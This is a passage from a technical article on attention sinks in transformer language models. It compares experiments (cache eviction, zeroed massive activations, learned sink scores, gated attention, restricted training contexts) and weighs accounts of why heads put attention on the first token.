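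The damage varies widely between models. These are perplexities on 400,000 tokens from books, with a cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama 2 7B and 2,048 for the others:

| Model | No initial tokens kept | One | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
| MPT 7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia 12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
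| Falcon 7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the softmax. Dropping the sink removes most of the denominator, so the weights on all other tokens rise. If a head gave the sink 90% of its attention, every other weight becomes ten times as large. A head that added almost nothing now adds a full average of value vectors, and later layers receive inputs unlike any in training.

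A slower method also discards the opening text but works well because it recomputes the keys and values of the whole window for each new token. The causal mask then leaves the oldest token in the window with only itself to attend to, so it can become a new sink. Without recomputation, the oldest token in the cache does not look like a first token, because the model computed its key and value while earlier tokens were still present.

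Keeping four initial tokens in the cache is up to 22.2 times faster than recomputation, and perplexity stays stable over 4 million tokens. This does not extend the context the model can use, because a head can still attend only to tokens in the cache.

Llama 2 7B benefits from a second, third and fourth initial token, while one is enough for the other models in the table. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models use several tokens when their training texts don't all start with the same one. Llama 2's developers added a BOS token to each paragraph before cutting the text into chunks, so most chunks began with an arbitrary token. That may also be why Llama 2 keeps its sink when the BOS token is missing.

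The no-op and over-mixing accounts both predict this collapse, because in both the sink limits what heads write. The line-break result is evidence against any account in which the opening tokens matter for their content.

### Zeroing or fixing a few values

Mingjie Sun and colleagues left the first tokens in place and changed only the massive activations, once, in the layer where those activations first appear. They changed at most four numbers in Llama 2 7B and two in the 13B model. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five sets of questions, where guessing would give about 40%.

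| Massive activations | 7B, perplexity | 7B, accuracy | 13B, perplexity | 13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. Zeroing massive activations damages the model, but replacing them with their means does not, so the model depends on their presence but not on their small variation from text to text. This may be because, without the large values, RMSNorm no longer shrinks the first token's other channels, and the token's key no longer aligns with the queries of sink heads.

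Mingjie Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases. They also split the attention output in Llama 2 7B into the contributions of spike tokens and of all other tokens. For the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the spike tokens' contribution was nearly the same at every position, and they saw a very similar pattern on other inputs. This is the most direct evidence for a bias in the value, at least in some layers. The experiment with averages is weaker evidence, because a head can still give a token whose state is fixed 90% of its attention from one position and 20% from another.

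The same researchers also tested register tokens in vision models by replacing the registers' states in every layer with averages over 10,000 images. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, stayed at 87.0% in the largest model and changed by at most 0.2 points in three smaller ones. The registers therefore do not need to collect information about the image, although the researchers who proposed them had supposed that they did collect it. As in the language models, the other tokens could still vary how strongly they attended to the constant vectors, so this result fits both a bias in the value and a no-op.

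### Removing whole heads

The no-op account predicts that removing an idle head does little harm, while removing only its sink does much more. Suppose a head puts 95% of its attention on a sink with a value of zero, and the other 5% on tokens whose average value has length 10. The head writes a vector of length 0.5, so removing it changes the residual stream by 0.5. Removing only the sink shifts all the attention to the other tokens, so the head writes a vector of length 10, a change of 9.5.

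In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three model families to see whether removing inactive heads is harmless. On average, they could remove more than 12% of heads in specific contexts and keep accuracy on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, within 1% of the original. This supports the no-op account for those heads.

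But 12% is far below the share of heads with a sink, which reaches 99% in Llama 3 8B at the usual threshold. A head that gives half of its attention to the first token can still move a lot of information with the other half, and a head that is idle on one text may be active on another.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues obtained their best results by measuring the size of each head's output. Selecting heads by their attention to the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive ones on average, so a head can be inactive without a sink.

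### Why damage does not prove need

These collapses may occur only because trained models have adapted to their sinks, even if they could have learned to work without them.

Xiao and colleagues trained two 160-million-parameter models with the same settings, except that one had an extra learned token at the start of every training text. Removing all the initial tokens from the ordinary model's cache raised its perplexity from about 18 to 27.87. Removing the extra token from the other model's cache raised its perplexity from about 18 to 1,235. With only that token kept in the cache, the second model predicted as well as the ordinary model did with two or four initial tokens. The second model had learned to rely on this particular token because it was always available, but it did not need a sink more than the ordinary model did.

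Adding sinks can also do harm. When Peng and colleagues put eight BOS tokens instead of one before each text, the loss on the text rose from 2.66 to 2.93 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.44 to 2.91 in Mistral 7B. Both models still had a BOS token to attend to, so at least part of the increase must come from the unfamiliar input.

To find out whether a model needs a sink, researchers therefore have to train it with another way to do the same job.

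### Giving attention somewhere else to go

Several methods add one more competitor to the softmax, which is not a token in the text. If this competitor has score $\beta_t$ and value $v'$, the head's output becomes

$$z_t = \frac{e^{\beta_t}\,v' + \sum_{j\le t} e^{s_{tj}}\,v_j}{e^{\beta_t} + \sum_{j\le t} e^{s_{tj}}}.$$

The methods differ in how they set the two quantities:

| Method | Score $\beta_t$ | Value $v'$ |
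|---|---|---|
| Added one | 0 | 0 |
| Learned sink score | One learned number per head | 0 |
| Learned key and value | $q_t \cdot k' / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, with $k'$ learned | Learned |

With a score of 0, the extra term in the denominator is $e^0 = 1$, and the weights on real tokens become

$$\alpha_{tj} = \frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{1+\sum_{i\le t} e^{s_{ti}}}.$$

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator lets a head's attention weights add up to less than one, so the head can be idle without a sink token. To bring the total weight on 1,000 equally scored tokens down to 10%, the head must lower all their scores to about −9.1. If the 1 is replaced with $e^\beta$, where $\beta$ is a learned sink score, the token scores can stay at 0 and $\beta$ can rise to about 9.1 instead.

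Sigmoid attention goes further and drops the competition between tokens. Each weight depends only on that token's own score:

$$\alpha_{tj} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_{tj}}}.$$

*How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, a blog post from MIT HAN Lab, the group behind the cache experiment, reports that Gu and colleagues saw no sinks when they replaced the softmax with operations that do not force the weights to sum to one. The no-op account predicts this result. The comparison with softmax needs care, however, because a weight of 0.3 is no longer a share of a fixed total, so the usual sink rate loses its meaning.

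Adding one to the softmax denominator has worked less well. Xiao and colleagues trained a third 160-million-parameter model this way, and it still depended on the start of the text. Its perplexity was 29,214 with no initial tokens in the cache, 19.90 with one, 18.27 with two and 18.01 with four. This result comes from one small model and one book, but it shows that a model may keep using the first tokens even when it has another place to put excess attention.

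OpenAI built learned sink scores into gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. MIT HAN Lab writes that this design and the lab's own extra token both solve the problem, but it reports no experiments on the OpenAI models.

In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of learned score in a model with 10 billion parameters. The score absorbed a large share of the attention in some heads, but the sink on the first token did not disappear completely.

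This result doesn't contradict the no-op account, which does not predict that heads will stop using the first token when given a purpose-built way to be idle. If the first token's value is also close to zero, $e^{\beta}$ and $e^{s_{t1}}$ affect the head's output only through their sum. Training then favors neither outlet over the other, and may leave the attention divided between them.

Another possible reason is that a learned score is the same for every query, while the first token's score can vary with the query. This would give the first token an advantage in heads that should be idle only at certain tokens. However, Guo and colleagues found that the first token's score varied little across queries in OLMo, so the advantage may be small.

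If a head has a learned key and value, the weight on that value can vary with the query. Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-2: a standard one, one with an extra sink token, and one with a learned $k'$ and $v'$ in each head. All three performed equally well, but only the version with the learned $k'$ and $v'$ had no massive activations.

The extra token passes through every layer, and the model still has to make its key distinctive in each one. A learned key $k'$ goes straight into the head and needs no large values in the residual stream. The experiment shows that massive activations are unnecessary once heads have their own fixed target. It does not show whether heads use that target as a no-op or as a way to add a bias, because $v'$ was unconstrained. Mingjie Sun and colleagues tested only a small GPT-2, so their experiment does not show whether the result holds for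 larger models.

### Gates that close a head

A gate leaves the softmax unchanged and acts on its result. Shangwen Sun and colleagues took up the idea from Qiu and colleagues, who proposed gated attention for large language models in 2025. In its usual form, the output of a head becomes

$$z_t' = g_t \odot z_t, \qquad g_t = \sigma(W_g\, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the rescaled copy of the current token's stream, $W_g$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. If the gate is 0.02, the head writes 2% of what it otherwise would, wherever its attention falls.

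Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with gates of three sizes. A gate could have one value for each channel, one for each head, or a single value for all heads at a given token. They also varied what the gate depends on:

| Gate depends on | Size of gate | Sink rate | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Current state of the token | Per channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
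| Current state of the token | Per head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Current state of the token | Single | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| Nothing (learned constant) | Per channel | 42.2% | 1,922 | 10.1 |
| Nothing (learned constant) | Per head | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| Nothing (learned constant) | Single | 44.3% | 1,797 | 10.2 |
| Position | – | 41.1% | 1,755 | 10.1 |
| Token embedding | – | 31.1% | 1,966 | 10.0 |

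When each head had its own gate that responded to the token's current state, the sinks almost vanished and the models predicted text as well as before. A single gate shared by all heads reduced the sinks much less, because it cannot turn off one head while leaving another on. Constant gates had almost no effect, because they weaken a head by the same amount on every input and cannot turn it off for prose and on for computer code.

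These results are the strongest support for the no-op account in models of this size. The ability to silence each head separately, depending on the input, replaces the sink. The number of extra parameters cannot be the reason, since one gate value per head adds very few parameters and works almost as well as one per channel.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues divide the gates into dynamic ones, which suppress sinks, and static ones, which do not. The gate based on the token embedding doesn't fit this division well, because it doesn't use the context but lowered the sink rate as much as the single dynamic gate did. For some heads, whether to be active may depend only on the current token, as in the toy model by Guo and colleagues, where the head is active after three particular characters. The embedding is enough to determine when such a head should be idle.

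The other accounts fare differently:

- Over-mixing is compatible with the result, because a closed gate also stops a head from mixing tokens.
- The bias in the value does worse. A gate can shrink a head's output but cannot add a constant to it, so a model that needed the constant should have kept its sinks or found the constant elsewhere.
- Tagging has the same difficulty, because a closed gate writes no tag.
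- Compression loses support too. The largest activation fell by about 95% with no cost in perplexity, so good predictions do not seem to require one enormous vector in the middle layers.

### Training without short contexts

Shangwen Sun and colleagues produced the model with very large activations but few sinks in a series of training runs that varied only the range of positions whose predictions counted toward the loss. Each model still processed its texts from the beginning.

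| Positions in the loss | Sink rate | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 5,411 | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 4,442 | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 42,365 | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 30,634 | 10.0 |

The longest context hardly matters as long as short contexts are included. Without them, sinks become much rarer and the largest activation grows.

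Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude from this that sinks mainly serve short-range prediction. They observe that sink heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, apart from the sink itself. Such a head has to ignore distant tokens, but the softmax gives each of them some weight. On their account, the first token absorbs this weight. A model trained only on long contexts would have less use for a sink.

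A sink cannot change the ratio between near and distant tokens, because it scales both down equally. It helps when no nearby token matches. Suppose a matching nearby token would score 10, the sink scores 8 and 1,000 distant tokens score 0:

| Case | Nearby match | Sink | Distant tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match, no sink | 96% | – | 4% |
| Match, with sink | 85% | 11% | 4% |
| No match, no sink | – | – | 100% |
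| No match, with sink | – | 75% | 25% |

The sink makes little difference when there is a match, but when there is none, it takes three quarters of the attention that would have gone to distant tokens. The short-range account can be read as the no-op account with an added claim, that heads are idle when nothing useful is nearby.

The researchers calculated every model's sink rate on 64-token texts, which seriously weakens the evidence. A model trained with a loss only from position 1,024 onwards never had to predict anything at those positions, and its heads may still have sinks at position 3,000. Measuring attention from later positions would settle this.

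The growth of the massive activations also casts doubt on whether the sinks have gone. If Chen and colleagues are right that concentrated gradients make these activations grow, fewer sinks should have led to smaller activations, unless the sinks survive at the later positions. The activations may also have grown because a model normally has to cancel them in time to predict the second token, and here that prediction did not count. But this cannot fully explain the growth, since the run with positions 2,048 to 4,096 reached only 7,193.

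The first three rows of the table don't have this problem, and they bear on the over-mixing account, which predicts more sinks with longer training contexts. The sink rate rose only from 42.1% to 46.0% when the longest context became 16 times as long, so the effect of context length is weak in these models. Barbero and colleagues saw a strong effect, but in much smaller models and with a shortest context limit of 128 tokens rather than 256, so the two results can both be right.

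### Sinks under sparse attention and at great length

Models for very long texts often restrict each head to a small part of the context. In the design by Lai and colleagues, a small extra component selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens for each query, so a head attends to at most 2,048 tokens however long the text is. The component learned to select the first block in all layers and heads, although nothing forces it to. In the two layers they plot, every sampled head gave a considerable share of its attention to the first token. Because so many queries select an early block, the researchers had to divide the work on that block among many processor units.

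The sink thus remains when heads no longer have to spread their attention over the whole text. This fits the no-op account, since even 2,048 selected tokens can all be irrelevant to a head. It fits less well with the idea that sinks exist only to prevent mixing in very long contexts, although some mixing can still occur among 2,048 tokens.

Neither this work nor the cache experiment shows whether a model needs a sink at extreme lengths. After further training on long texts, a sparse model with 109 billion parameters scored about as well as one with full attention on two benchmarks with contexts of 128,000 tokens (72.1 against 72.0 on RULER, and 45.9 against 46.5 on HELMET). But the sparse design keeps its sinks, so the comparison doesn't test whether a model can do without them. The models that Xiao and colleagues ran over 4 million tokens also kept their sinks, and they attended only to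 the few thousand tokens in the cache at any moment.

### Helping the sink form earlier

Peng and colleagues instead tried to strengthen the sink during training. They noticed that a model with about a billion parameters has not finished forming its sink after 20 billion training tokens, and designed two methods to make the sink form faster.

The first method leaves the prediction at the BOS token out of the loss. From that prediction, the model can learn only which tokens tend to open a text, and Peng and colleagues argue that learning this interferes with turning the BOS token into a sink. The second method, force-sink masking, reserves 16 channels of the residual stream for the first position. In every layer, it sets all other channels to zero at the first position and the reserved channels to zero at all other positions. The first token then has a distinctive state from the start, without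 massive activations.

They trained both versions on 20 billion tokens at three learning rates and compared them with gated attention and with a baseline. Gated attention adds a whole linear layer to each attention layer, so they enlarged the feed-forward layers of the other models to make the sizes similar. The table gives sink rates and average accuracy on five standard tasks, in per cent:

| Method | Sink rate, rate 0.0003 | Accuracy | Sink rate, rate 0.0004 | Accuracy | Sink rate, rate 0.0005 | Accuracy |
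|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54.1 | 52.26 | 68.0 | 53.38 | 33.2 | 54.03 |
| Gated attention | 0.5 | 54.55 | 0.8 | 55.36 | 1.0 | 55.97 |
| Force-sink masking | 71.3 | 54.60 | 74.7 | 55.35 | 76.4 | 55.94 |
| No loss at BOS | 50.6 | 53.93 | 54.9 | 53.92 | 57.3 | 55.43 |

Both methods beat the baseline at every learning rate, and Peng and colleagues conclude that forming the sink earlier helps training. Their results contradict their other claim, that a higher sink rate consistently goes with better performance. Gated attention has almost no sinks and does as well as force-sink masking, which has the most. Dropping the loss at BOS lowered the sink rate at two of the three learning rates and still improved accuracy. The best-scoring baseline had the fewest sinks.

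A simpler explanation, based on the no-op account, is that giving heads some way to be idle early in training may help, whether or not it is a sink. A gate lets heads be idle from early in training, and force-sink masking gives them an easy target from the first step. This explanation fits the third method, removing the loss at BOS, less well because that method did not reliably produce more sinks.

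The advantage also fades with more training, and the baseline had caught up after 100 billion tokens. Across the last three checkpoints, gated attention, dropping the loss at BOS and two variants of force-sink masking differed from the baseline by between −0.51 and +0.33 points on average. The baseline itself varied by 0.47 points over these checkpoints, so the differences are comparable to the noise. The paper nevertheless states that its two methods "consistently outperform the baseline" at this scale. At the end of training, the model with gated attention had a sink rate of 2.4% and an average accuracy of 61.56%, compared with 85.6% and 61.58% for the baseline.
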